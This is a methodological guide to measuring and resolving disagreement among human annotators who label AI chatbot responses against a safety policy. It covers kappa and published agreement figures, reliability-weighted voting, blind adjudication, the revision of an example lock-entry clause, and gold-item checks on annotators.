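A and B's kappa of 0.59 is "moderate", but its confidence interval runs from "fair" to "substantial", so the label is not very informative. Their kappa on the balanced set would be "almost perfect", even though they disagreed just as often there. A developer should set its own requirement for each use. Labels for a first version of a guard model can contain a fair number of random errors, but a test used to decide whether to release a model needs more accurate labels, especially for severe harms.

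### Published figures

Developers and researchers report agreement in so many ways that their figures are hard to compare. The table puts recent work first.

| Source | Task | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026 | Three people label responses safe or unsafe | 87.7% unanimous on average | Raw |
| The same | The same | Mean Fleiss' kappa of 0.786 | Corrected |
| He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026 | Two people choose among four actions | 85.5% agreement | Raw |
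| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | People compared with the test's own labels | 81.6% agreement on average | Raw |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Three models check responses against OpenAI's Model Spec | 68% to 77% for each pair | Raw |
| The same | The same | Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 | Corrected |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | InstructGPT's annotators choose the better response | 72.6% agreement | Raw |
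| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers choose the better response | About 63% agreement | Raw |

The tasks in this table differ too much for the figures to show steady progress since 2022. In the two projects from 2022, annotators chose the better of two responses, often when neither was bad. In the newer projects, they mostly judged whether a response broke a rule. High agreement was also possible well before the recent projects, since the 2021 hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.78.

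The raw agreement expected by chance also varies between tasks. Two people who choose between two responses at random will agree about half the time. If the annotators favoured neither position and recorded no ties, 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and 63% to about 0.26. Ouyang and colleagues also measured agreement among people who had produced none of InstructGPT's training data, and found that it was 77.3%. This suggests that the original team's agreement didn't come from its members getting used to each other.

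Unanimity is a stricter standard than agreement between pairs. When three people split two to one, one pair out of three still agrees. The 87.7% unanimity in *CourtGuard* therefore corresponds to about 92% agreement between pairs, again assuming three labels on every response. With ten annotators, unanimity would be rare except in the clearest cases. A published figure is useful only if it comes with the number of annotators, the choice of labels and how common each label was.

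### What agreement does not show

Annotators can agree and be wrong. If the bypass paragraph in R3 came at the end of a very long response, A and B might both stop reading before reaching it and label the response safe. Their mistake would count as agreement in every measure described here.

Adding annotators makes the majority label more accurate only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three annotators each label 10% of responses wrongly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8% of responses. If their errors all come from the same misleading example in their training material, the majority is still wrong on 10%, even though the annotators agree on every response.

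Showing annotators the same suggested label can raise agreement without making their labels more accurate. Ji and colleagues credit their combination of human and AI annotation with making labels much more consistent. The labels may also have become more accurate, but consistency alone can't establish that, because annotators who all see GPT-4's suggestion before choosing a label may agree only because they all accepted it.

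*KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) presents a measure of agreement for tasks such as marking objects in pictures, and tests it on simulated groups of annotators. Scores were higher among annotators who shared a convention, and fell noticeably when annotators were split into two camps of similar size with different conventions, even if there were more annotators overall. For L1, a developer could raise agreement on cases like R3 by hiring only people who think that living in a flat makes someone "entitled" to enter it, but the higher score would not show whether that reading is right.

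A developer needs gold labels to find errors that annotators share. Suppose experts review the 200 responses in the original table and decide that 30 are unsafe. They confirm all 12 that A and B both labelled unsafe, along with 5 that only A caught and 3 that only B caught. The other 10 are among the 174 that both annotators labelled safe. A's accuracy is 92%, but she found only 17 of the 30 unsafe responses, or 57%. Accuracy has the same weakness as observed agreement when most responses are safe, so the developer should report missed violations and false alarms separately.

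Gold labels can also be wrong. Suleymanov and colleagues looked at cases where their system disagreed with the labels in existing safety tests. One test labeled as safe a response that recommended cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. The researchers argue convincingly that the response breaks the MLCommons policy's rule against presenting misinformation as fact. Because they only drew examples from their system's disagreements, the examples can't show how common such errors are. Their own "gold standard" labels are majority votes of three annotators, who were split on more than a third of the Puzzler responses. Those labels are a reasonable reference, but less reliable than labels that experts have discussed and agreed on.

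Agreement between annotators also doesn't show whether each of them is consistent over time. To measure this, a developer can give A some of the same responses several weeks later, without her earlier labels, and compare the two sets using the same formulas as for two annotators. Rare labels cause the same problem here. The developer should hide the repeated responses among new ones, and the policy must not have changed between the two rounds. Memorable responses are a poor choice because A may recall what she decided.

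How consistently annotators repeat their own labels helps to explain how often they disagree with each other. Suppose A and B each repeat their own earlier label 97% of the time. Two people who read the policy identically but were this inconsistent would still disagree on about 3% of responses. A and B disagree on 7%, so a little under half of their disagreement may come from this inconsistency. The rest suggests a stable difference in how they apply L1. If each repeated their earlier labels only 93% of the time, inconsistency alone could explain the 7%.

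### How many responses and annotators to pay for

The number of responses needed depends on what the developer wants to find out. Estimating kappa to within 0.10 takes about 850 responses if unsafe ones are as rare as in the original table, and about 100 for the balanced set. Both figures come from the formula for the standard error and assume that the annotators disagree on 7% of responses.

A developer can save money by adding responses likely to be unsafe, such as ones a guard model has flagged. But kappa then measures agreement on the enriched set, not on the model's ordinary output, and the set will lack violations that the guard model can't detect. A safer approach is to label both an enriched set and a smaller random sample, and report the two results separately.

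A developer running a test to compare two models has to divide its budget between more responses and more annotators per response. A thousand labels could cover 1,000 responses once or 50 responses 20 times. *Building better AI benchmarks*, a Google Research article (Korn and Welty, 2026), reports that most researchers use one to five annotators per item and argues that this is often too few.

The evidence comes from simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fitted a statistical model to existing datasets and used it to generate labels for a simulated human group and two simulated AI models. One AI model's labels followed the same pattern as the human group's, and the other's had some random noise added. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of human labels that would reliably identify the better model, varying the total from 100 to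 50,000 and the number of annotators per item from 1 to 500.

The answer depended on how they scored the models. One score was accuracy against the majority label. On DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, this score needed 1,000 labels and worked best with one annotator per conversation. Adding annotators made the majority label more predictable, which helped the worse model as well as the better one. On a fixed budget, it also meant fewer conversations, so the results varied more.

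The other main score compared the whole distribution of labels, so it distinguishes a response that 90% of people consider unsafe from one that 55% consider unsafe. On DICES, this score needed only 500 labels, with 80 annotators per conversation. Across the datasets, Pandita and colleagues found at least one score for which 1,000 labels or fewer were enough, almost always with more than ten annotators per item.

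With 80 annotators per conversation, 500 labels cover only about six conversations, too few to test a safety policy. The simulation treats items as random draws from one population, whereas a real policy has clauses on locks, medicines, weapons and many other subjects, and each clause needs examples. The best number of annotators also depended on the statistic. For the same score on DICES, it was 80 for the strongest statistical significance and seven for the narrowest confidence interval. The researchers hadn't checked their recommendations against newly collected labels because they couldn't afford to.

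The simulation also drew each item's labels separately, as if a new group of people had labelled every item. But real annotators label many items, and a strict one is strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real labels together with the people who gave them. In a dataset of social media comments, the same people had labelled all 20 comments in a batch. Allowing for the batches raised the number of labels needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

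In the later study, accuracy needed 5,000 labels on DICES, with 40 annotators per conversation. The earlier study had recommended one annotator for the same score and dataset. The two studies generated their labels differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but neither study's exact numbers are safe to copy. When the researchers made the two models more alike, accuracy couldn't reliably separate them even with 50,000 labels. A developer that expects a small improvement between model versions may need far more labels than it can afford, or a more sensitive score.

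For L1, a sensible plan would vary the number of annotators per response according to the purpose. To measure agreement, the developer could buy two labels on each of about 850 randomly chosen responses, rotating the pairs of annotators so that the result doesn't depend on two people. To compare how often two versions of the model break the clause, it should generally spend money on more responses before adding annotators. For a few dozen contested responses like R3, ten or more annotators would show whether opinion is evenly divided or one person disagrees with the rest. In every case the developer should record which annotator gave each label, because otherwise nobody can tell whether disagreement is spread across the team or comes from a few unusually strict people. Pandita and colleagues point out that public datasets often omit this information.

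## Finding out why annotators disagree and settling the label

A developer can learn from a kappa of 0.59 that A and B often disagree about which responses break L1, but not whether to retrain the annotators, rewrite the clause or accept that they hold different views about break-ins.

### Three causes, three remedies

Oesterling and colleagues divide disagreements by cause. An operational failure occurs when an annotator misunderstands the task or performs it badly. Policy ambiguity occurs when the policy's wording allows more than one reading. A value disagreement occurs when people hold different views of what is harmful. Any of these could produce opposite labels for R3, the response that gives lawful advice but adds a paragraph on bypassing the lock.

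| Cause | How it could arise with R3 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Operational failure | One annotator stops reading before the bypass paragraph | Clearer task instructions, training and checks |
| Policy ambiguity | Both read the paragraph but understand "entitled" differently | A clearer policy |
| Value disagreement | They differ on whether a locked-out resident should get this kind of help | A decision about whose view the policy will follow |

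Applying the wrong remedy wastes money and can do harm. If a trainer corrects annotators for disagreeing about "entitled", the annotators learn to guess the trainer's opinion, and the clause stays vague. If the policy's author rewrites L1 because an annotator skipped a paragraph, everyone has to learn a new clause that doesn't fix the cause of the disagreement.

Operational failures are usually the easiest to identify. Both annotators quoted the bypass paragraph and cited L1 in their rationales for R3, so neither missed the paragraph or judged the user instead of the response. The developer should also confirm that both had the same edition of the policy and saw the whole conversation. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends making such checks in a small pilot, before a confusing instruction leads to thousands of bad labels in the main project.

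Policy ambiguity and value disagreement are harder to separate. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule in Anthropic's constitution about encouraging "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is ambiguous, but any clarification would favour some people's understanding of those values over others'. "Entitled" has the same problem on a smaller scale. Defining it as living in the flat favours the person who has been sleeping there, while defining it as having a legal right to enter favours whoever signed the lease. An annotator may unknowingly choose the reading that gives the result she considers fair.

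A developer can partly separate disagreement about wording from disagreement about values by asking both annotators to label R3 again under each definition. If their labels match under both definitions, the wording caused their original disagreement. The developer can then ask them which definition the policy should use. If their answers differ, they also disagree about values, but the developer now knows what the disagreement is about.

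### Inferring an annotator's rules from her labels

Asking annotators about individual items is too slow for a large project, and they may not know their own reasons. Oesterling and colleagues at Apple therefore developed Annotator Policy Models, which use only an annotator's labels to infer the rules she seems to follow.

The method first describes each text as a list of concepts. The researchers had GPT-4o go through BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and list words and phrases that bear on safety. They merged similar entries, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition", and ended up with 483 concepts. A program then marks which concepts each text mentions, about ten on average, but not whether the mentions are harmful. The researchers can therefore compare every annotator's labels against the same facts.

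The developer then fits a simple model to one annotator's labels. One version gives each concept a weight of zero or more and predicts "unsafe" when the weights of the concepts present reach a threshold. The other is a list of rules, each combining a few concepts, and predicts "unsafe" if any rule matches. For L1, a rule might be "usable instructions for entry AND user locked out by another resident". Both versions predict "safe" by default. To compare two annotators, the developer looks for rules that appear in only one annotator's list.

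The researchers checked this on two invented annotators with known habits. They told GPT-4o to label texts as "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. The method correctly produced a model for Alice that relied on drug concepts and one for Bob that relied on weapon concepts.

Oesterling and colleagues also tested how well the fitted models predicted labels not used in the fitting, which came from five language models and from the original human annotators of two datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 91%. They summarise this as over 80%, which overstates the results for WildGuardMix, where no fitted model exceeded 80%. In safety work, missed unsafe items matter more than overall accuracy. For the language models' labels, the rule lists found between 47% and 78% of the unsafe items in BeaverTails and between 48% and 62% in WildGuardMix,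 so the lists only partly explain why the language models labelled items unsafe.

The researchers also tested whether the concepts drove the labels. They took a text that an annotator, again a language model, had labelled unsafe and identified the concepts behind the fitted model's prediction. GPT-4o then edited the text as little as possible to remove those concepts. If the annotator now answered "safe", as the fitted model did, the concepts had probably affected its original label. The annotator and the fitted model agreed on most of the edited texts. Some edits were poor, such as adding a note that the description was fictional while leaving the dangerous content in place. Almost any annotator would also answer "safe" once a dangerous item was replaced with a harmless one, so a match is only modest evidence that the method found one annotator's particular rules.

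The most useful results come from human labels, in DICES, the 350 chatbot conversations with 123 raters each that Pandita and colleagues used in their simulations. Lora Aroyo and colleagues built DICES, which *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes, to study how safety judgements vary. Many of the users were trying to provoke the chatbot, and safety experts supplied gold labels. Oesterling and colleagues made a new concept list for these conversations that included behaviour, such as the model asking a follow-up question. They then compared each person's inferred rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels, and found three patterns:

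- Some people labelled a conversation unsafe when the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot's response was safe.
- Some labelled a response unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

The researchers classify the first pattern as an operational failure, because annotators were supposed to judge the response. They attribute the disputes over changing the subject and asking questions to ambiguity in the policy. The experts considered such responses safe, but the instructions didn't clearly say so, and a friendly question can encourage a user to continue. A developer could fix the first problem by redesigning the screen, and the others by adding a sentence about each behaviour to the policy.

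However, the researchers made this classification themselves, and the fitted models can't make it. A rule against changing the subject fits equally well whether the annotator thinks the policy forbids doing so or knows the policy allows it and objects. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which annotators disagree about what, but not why. Someone still has to read rationales or talk to the annotators to find out.

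Another limit is that the fitted models can't show that two people treat permission differently if the concept list has no entry for permission. The method also counts only evidence that a text is unsafe, but under L1, permission can make a response acceptable. A developer would therefore need to rephrase the concept as something like "user mentions no permission" for the method to find the dispute over R3.

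### How much of the disagreement is about values

DICES records each rater's age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity, so researchers can look for differences between groups. Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to the majority label within each group. The rules for millennials, but not those for older people, classified a reply as unsafe when the chatbot kindly changed the subject after a false claim. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature, then asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennials considered this unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters labelled this unsafe, perhaps because they took it as medical advice, while raters with a high-school education or less labelled it safe.

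These examples show that groups can differ, but not by how much. To measure how much of the disagreement the rules explained, the researchers took the conversations that one group labelled unsafe and another labelled safe, and calculated the share that matched a rule found only in the stricter group's list and no rule that both groups had. A share of 1 would mean that the distinctive rules accounted for all of these disagreements. The share varied widely between pairs of groups and was low for white raters compared with others. The researchers don't claim that identity causes the differences, and they warn against using the rules to predict what any individual will think.

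Estimates for combinations of traits can be very uncertain. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), Christopher Homan and colleagues modelled how DICES ratings varied with the raters' backgrounds. One combined effect involving Indigenous raters was −0.07, with an interval from about −2.0 to 1.8. The estimated probability that the effect had the right sign was 0.54, barely above chance. The data can't settle whether these raters differ from everyone else, probably because few raters had that combination of traits, so the near-zero estimate isn't evidence that they agree.

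*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measured the contribution of people's backgrounds more directly. The researchers had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They deliberately included many borderline prompts, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. They also collected the raters' demographic details and surveyed their values, moral views and empathy.

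| What the statistical model used | Share of variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| The prompt's content | 27.3% |
| Raters' traits | 2.3% |
| Raters' traits and combinations of traits | 6.9% |

The figures come from separate models, so they can't be added together. People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower ones. These effects are all small, so a demographically balanced team won't necessarily have a balanced range of opinions, and an annotator's age and politics are weak predictors of how she will label a particular item.

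Traits may explain little because the questionnaires didn't measure what mattered. Li and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict individual ratings. When GPT-5 had seen a person's ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions for the remaining 50 were off by 19.5 points on average. With the group's average ratings instead, the error was 25.6 points. People therefore have consistent rating habits that group averages conceal. Some of the improvement could come from learning that a person gives high numbers to everything, which reflects how they use the scale and not necessarily their values.

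Li and colleagues conclude that developers should model disagreement instead of averaging it away. But their raters did descriptive annotation, judging prompts by their own values with no policy to apply. A team applying L1 should disagree less over values. The same caution applies to DICES, where the instructions left open how to treat changing the subject and asking follow-up questions.

Researchers disagree about what to do with the differences that remain. Some hold that each policy needs one answer per item, because a chatbot must either show the locked-out user the bypass paragraph or withhold it, and should treat other users the same way. They also argue that the developer chose whose values count by writing the policy, and that an annotator who labels by different values undermines that choice.

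The other position is that a single label presents a contested judgement as a fact. DICES keeps the ratings as distributions across groups so that researchers can try different ways of combining them. Kraus and Kroll argue that how to treat disagreement depends on how subjective the task is. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is noise. When annotators decide whether a statement is sexist, they draw on their own experience, and their disagreement is information worth keeping. Other tasks fall between these two because guidelines can define them well but some reasonable disagreement remains.

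Kraus and Kroll also warn against forcing agreement through definitions. They retell a story about UCLA researchers who defined television violence so tightly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The annotators agreed with each other, but few viewers would have accepted that classification. A developer could make the same mistake by defining "entitled" as having one's name on the lease. Annotators would find that definition easy to apply, but it would wrongly imply that a teenager isn't entitled to enter her own home.

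The case for settling on one answer is stronger when labels apply a safety policy, because the company has to act on the label and a user can't appeal to a distribution of opinions. The individual labels are still worth keeping, since storing them takes almost no effort and they show the policy's author which clauses many people would reject.

### Voting

The simplest way to settle a label is by majority vote. This takes little effort and works well when annotators make occasional, unrelated mistakes on items with a clear answer. But if 62 of the 123 DICES raters call a response safe and 61 call it unsafe, a majority vote records the same label as it would if all 123 called it safe.

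Using the majority label discards some groups' judgements more than others'. Oesterling and colleagues compared each demographic group's rules with rules fitted to the overall majority label. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations they considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. The rules of Gen Z, college-educated, female and white raters were closer to the overall result, and each of these was the largest group in its category. The majority labels don't record the other groups' objections, so a model trained on them would not learn from those objections.

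The researchers suggest adding the smaller groups' distinctive rules to the majority's, so that the combined model flags anything that any group considers harmful. This protects people who would be outvoted. But the rules can only mark a text as unsafe, so each added group makes the combined policy stricter, and a group that thinks the chatbot refuses too much has no influence. This is a serious objection for a developer worried about over-refusal.

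A majority can also be wrong because most of the annotators were careless. If two people skim R3 and one reads it to the end, the careful reader is outvoted.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

The developer can instead weight each annotator's votes by how reliable that annotator is. Measuring reliability seems to require the correct labels, which the developer is still trying to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, where several observers may record the same fact about a patient differently and nobody knows the true answer.

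*Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes the procedure as a loop:

1. Guess the correct labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and count how often each annotator gave each label to items of each kind.
3. Use those error rates to calculate new guesses, which give reliable annotators more influence.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

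For three annotators, the calculation in the third step is

P(k) ∝ πₖ × C₁(k, l₁) × C₂(k, l₂) × C₃(k, l₃).

Here πₖ is the share of all items whose true label is k, l₁ is the label annotator 1 gave, and C₁(k, l₁) is the probability that she gives that label when the true label is k. The symbol ∝ means that the results for "safe" and "unsafe" still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose 10% of items are unsafe. Annotators D and E each have a sensitivity of 0.60, which means that they catch 60% of unsafe items, and a specificity of 0.95, which means that they correctly pass 95% of safe ones. Annotator F has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98. D and E label a response safe, and F labels it unsafe. The two possibilities are then:

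- Unsafe: 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0152
- Safe: 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.0162

The probability that the response is unsafe is 0.0152 / (0.0152 + 0.0162), or about 0.48. D and E miss 40% of unsafe items, so their "safe" votes are weak evidence, while F rarely labels a safe item unsafe. A majority vote would have recorded "safe" with no sign of doubt. The developer should send this item to adjudication rather than round 0.48 down to "safe", and should do the same with any other item whose probability isn't close to 0 or 1.

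The probability depends on figures that the developer may not know well. It would be 0.68 if 20% of items were unsafe and 0.31 if only 5% were. A developer that deliberately adds risky responses to a batch therefore can't reuse the prevalence it estimated from ordinary responses.

The formula also assumes that, for a given true label, annotators make their mistakes independently. If D and E always gave the same label, E's vote would add no information to D's, and removing it would raise the probability of "unsafe" from 0.48 to 0.69.

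Starting the loop from a majority vote is risky when most of the team shares an error, because F's correct labels will then look like mistakes. Including some gold labels helps prevent this. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine labels from two language models, starting it with 400 human labels.

Even with gold labels, reliability weighting assumes that each item has one true label and that disagreement comes from error. Suppose most of a team takes "entitled" to mean living in the flat, and one annotator consistently takes it to mean having a legal right to enter. The calculation will treat her consistent disagreement as a high error rate and reduce her influence on every other item, including those where she is the only careful reader. When annotators disagree over values or an ambiguous clause, reliability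 weighting can give a minority even less influence than a simple vote would. It is better used after the developer has dealt with the policy's known ambiguities.

### Adjudicating without knowing who said what

In adjudication, someone reviews an item that annotators labelled differently and decides its label. The obvious way to do this is to have a senior reviewer read both labels and choose one. This is quick, but the reviewer may favour an annotator she trusts, and if she misreads the policy, her mistake becomes the official label.

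*Guarding with Judgment*, by He, Cheng and colleagues, used a more careful procedure. Two people from a pool of five labelled each item independently, and a language model assessed it separately. The item went to adjudication unless all three agreed. A lead adjudicator from outside the pool and a second language model then each proposed an answer. The three pool members who had not labelled the item compared the two proposals, without knowing which one the model had written, and voted.

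Voters don't see who wrote each proposal, so they can't defer to the lead adjudicator's seniority or dismiss a proposal because a machine wrote it. Excluding the original annotators also prevents anyone from voting to defend her own label.

Adjudication covered the 4,032 decisions on which the two people had disagreed and another 932 on which they had agreed but the model differed. These 932 are especially valuable to check because both people may have made the same mistake, although the model's disagreement doesn't prove that they did.

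If every contested item received one human proposal and three votes, adjudication added almost 20,000 human judgements to the roughly 55,600 original ones, an increase of about 36%. A developer could reserve this procedure for severe harms and gold labels, and use a single reviewer elsewhere. The voters also come from the same pool as the annotators, so the vote will not overturn a convention that the whole team shares.

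When a dispute comes from the policy's wording, the developer should use adjudication to decide what the policy means and then change the policy. Blind adjudication would produce a label for R3, perhaps by a two-to-one vote between the lead adjudicator's proposed "unsafe" and the model's proposed "safe". But if "entitled" stayed undefined, the next case involving a locked-out user would lead to the same argument, and three different voters might decide it the other way.

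### Getting useful advice from experts

Changing a policy takes experts' time, so it matters what a developer asks them to do. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, compared several ways of using experts to revise a codebook, the document that defines a research project's labels. The codebook had 29 labels, plus "none", for what tutors do in online mathematics lessons, such as giving a hint. Two education experts had spent six months annotating transcripts, discussing disagreements and improving the codebook.

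The researchers went back to the experts' earliest version of the codebook and had six language models from different companies use it to label 6,595 things tutors had said. They measured the models' disagreement by entropy and used the contested cases to guide three kinds of expert work. Experts edited revisions that a model had proposed, answered a model's questions about unclear boundaries, or labelled contested cases and explained their reasons. In the last two, a model turned the experts' input into new codebook entries.

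To test each codebook, the six models applied it to 4,032 other items that the experts had already labelled.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | Not measured | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited a model's proposals | 0.9 hours | 52.0% or 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labelled cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
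| Experts' own final version | About 300 hours on the whole project | 57.8% |

The ranges reflect different ways of using the same expert input. Editing a model's proposals achieved almost nothing, perhaps because the model had already guessed which side of each boundary the experts would choose, and its guesses were plausible enough for the experts to accept. Labelling contested cases forced the experts to choose a side themselves. They had nothing to defer to, because they didn't see the models' answers or know which label had caused a case to be selected. On the ten labels that had caused the most disagreement, the F1 score rose from 0.295 to 0.568, compared with 0.429 for the experts' own final version.

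This comparison doesn't show that three hours can replace six months. The same two experts had already finished the long project, so their explanations drew on what they had learned from it. They also did the three tasks in the same order, with labelling last, and may have improved with practice. The experts agreed on the 4,032 test labels while the codebook was still changing and didn't revisit them, so their final codebook may have lost marks wherever they had changed their minds. Language models applied every codebook, and He, Zhou and colleagues note that one written to suit models may be harder for people to use.

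The comparison between editing and explaining is useful for safety work, though it comes from one project about teaching. A developer revising L1 should ask its policy experts to label a dozen contested lock cases and give their reasons before it shows them a draft amendment. In the same study, the researchers combined the six models' labels in eight ways, including majority vote and the method of Dawid and Skene. The choice of method made little difference with the best codebooks but mattered more with the weak ones, which suggests that a developer should fix its policy before looking for a better way to combine labels.

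### Amending L1

Suppose the policy experts label a set of lockouts and find that their reasons keep returning to one fact, which is that nobody in the conversation can check who lives where. A burglar can type "my flatmate changed the lock" as easily as a tenant can. A locksmith can ask for proof, but the chatbot usually can't. The experts therefore stop trying to define "entitled" perfectly and amend the clause:

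> L1, version 2. A response must not give usable instructions for entering a building or vehicle without permission from someone entitled to enter. A user's unverified claim to be entitled or to have permission does not count. The response may explain in general terms how locks work and describe lawful ways to get back in.

R3 now breaks L1 under either reading of "entitled", because the user's account of both his home and his tenancy is unverified. R2, which offers only the landlord, the police and a locksmith, still complies.

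The amendment resolves the ambiguity through a value choice, giving more weight to the person behind the door than to the honest tenant, who must now wait for and pay a locksmith. An annotator who thinks this choice is unfair can still apply the policy while disagreeing with it. The policy's author should record her objection, because many similar objections would be a reason to reconsider the choice.

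Other parts of the policy have to change too. The instruction to accept the user's account unless the conversation contradicts it now needs an exception for claims of entitlement under L1. The two examples with identical lock-picking steps no longer illustrate the boundary, because the response to the locked-out man now breaks the clause too. "Unverified" needs a definition, for example that only a check by the company running the service counts as verification. The clause on danger to life still takes priority, so a response may explain how to reach a child shut in a hot car.

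The developer should record the ruling so that reviewers can use it as a precedent:

> The ruling on R3 is that saying "my flatmate changed the lock" does not entitle the user to enter, because nobody has verified the claim. The label is unsafe, with moderate severity, under L1 version 2. The rejected alternative was to accept anyone who says he lives there. The recorded objection to the ruling is that honest tenants lose a quick way in.

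A precedent like this helps with cases the clause doesn't mention, such as a user who says he owns the locked van he wants to open, because the reason in the ruling applies to him too. Without the reason, a reviewer would have to decide whether a ruling about flats also covered vans.

Next, the developer has to find the labels that the amendment affects. Version 2 only makes L1 stricter, so responses that annotators labelled unsafe under version 1 remain unsafe. The developer needs to review responses that contain usable instructions and that an annotator labelled safe or unresolved because of a user's claim. If annotators recorded clause numbers and rationales, a search for L1 together with words such as "permission", "tenant" and "entitled" will find most of them. The developer should also check a random sample of the other safe labels under L1, because some annotators will have relied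 on a user's claim without recording it. Gold labels need the same review, or annotators who apply the new clause correctly will fail checks based on the old one.

Each relabelled item should keep both its old and new labels, each marked with the policy version it followed. Otherwise a change in the policy can be mistaken for a change in the model. If the share of responses that break L1 rises from 2% to 3% in the month after the amendment, the developer should label a sample of the previous month's responses under version 2 before concluding that the model has become less safe.

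## Training, checking and supporting annotators

An annotator who learned version 1 is used to believing a user who says he lives in the flat, but after the amendment to L1, that habit produces wrong labels under version 2. The developer has to notice this, as well as annotators who never understood the clause, stopped reading carefully or let a chatbot do the work. It can do so with a cycle of tests, practice, checks and retraining. Much of this cycle is in a Chinese national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), which took effect in November 2025.

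### Before the first real label

Candidates first take a qualification test, in which they read the policy and label responses that experts have already labelled. The Chinese standard requires them to pass an exam on the rules, the labelling tool, recognising safety risks, data security and the relevant law before they start work. A test screens out people who haven't read the policy or can't follow it, but not people who read closely during the test and skim once hired. It can also reject good candidates. If a test had included R3 under version 1, careful readers would have failed because they understood "entitled" differently from the examiner.

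Practice items come with answers and explanations. After the annotator labels the locked-out man's conversation, the screen shows that R3 is unsafe because nobody has verified that he lives there. This feedback corrects a misreading straight away, but she may memorise the case instead of the rule. She might learn that flats are a problem and still pass instructions for opening a van because the user says he owns it. Practice items should therefore vary the setting while keeping the deciding fact the same.

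In group calibration, several annotators label the same hard cases alone and then compare their answers with a policy expert. This exposes differences they wouldn't notice working alone, such as one annotator's belief that a photograph of a lease counts as verification. A confident annotator can persuade the others to agree on something the policy doesn't say, but collecting the labels before the discussion limits this risk. The expert should also add any new ruling to the policy, since some annotators will have missed the meeting.

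### Checking work in progress

Once the work has begun, the developer can hide gold items, which are responses with gold labels, among the ordinary responses. Gold items catch carelessness and misunderstandings on settled cases, but they don't test judgement on disputed cases, which have no settled label. They also stop working if annotators learn to recognise them, so the developer should replace them regularly and make them look like the other responses.

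A second review of a random sample can catch mistakes on kinds of response missing from the gold items, but it misses errors that the annotator and the reviewer share. The State Administration for Market Regulation requires at least one reviewer other than the annotator to approve every item of safety data. If more than 5% of the safety items in a batch fail the check, the organiser must discard the batch. With 1,000 safety items, a 51st failure would therefore force the organiser to discard up to 949 good labels. This gives the organiser a strong reason to train people well, but it also tempts a reviewer to overlook that failure.

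Feedback can stop a mistake before an annotator repeats it hundreds of times, if it identifies the policy clause and the condition she got wrong. If she learns only that her score has fallen, she may start choosing "unsafe" whenever she has doubts. Feedback can't correct errors that no check has found. It can also spread a reviewer's misreading of the policy, so annotators need a way to challenge it.

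After a major rule change, the Chinese standard requires annotators to complete new training and take another exam, and those who fail lose their permission to work, at least temporarily. The exam for version 2 of L1 should concentrate on cases that the two versions treat differently, because an annotator who had never read the amendment could pass an exam made up of other cases. Even a good exam won't identify annotators who know the new rule but slip back into the old habit when busy, so the developer should add gold items on unverified claims for the next few weeks.

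### What 20 gold items can show

Suppose an annotator gets 17 of 20 gold items right. Her observed accuracy p is 0.85, but a different 20 items might have given a different result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true accuracies that fit such a score:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of items and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives (0.85 + 0.096 ± 0.184) / 1.192, or roughly 0.64 to 0.95. Her score is therefore consistent with both an excellent annotator who had a bad week and one who is wrong about a third of the time.

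Dismissing an annotator for scoring 17 out of 20 on gold items would be unjustified. In a team of 100 people who are all 95% accurate, about eight would score 17 or lower on a set of 20. A pass mark of 17 also lets weak annotators through, because someone with a true accuracy of 75% reaches it about 23% of the time. If the annotator labelled 200 gold items and got 170 right, the confidence interval for her accuracy would narrow to between 0.79 and 0.89.

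The developer should also look at which items she got wrong. If five of the 20 were unsafe and she missed three, her detection rate for violations is 0.4, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.77. A poor score on 20 items is a good reason to read her three mistakes, talk to her about them and give her more gold items. One of the gold labels may still follow version 1.

### Drift

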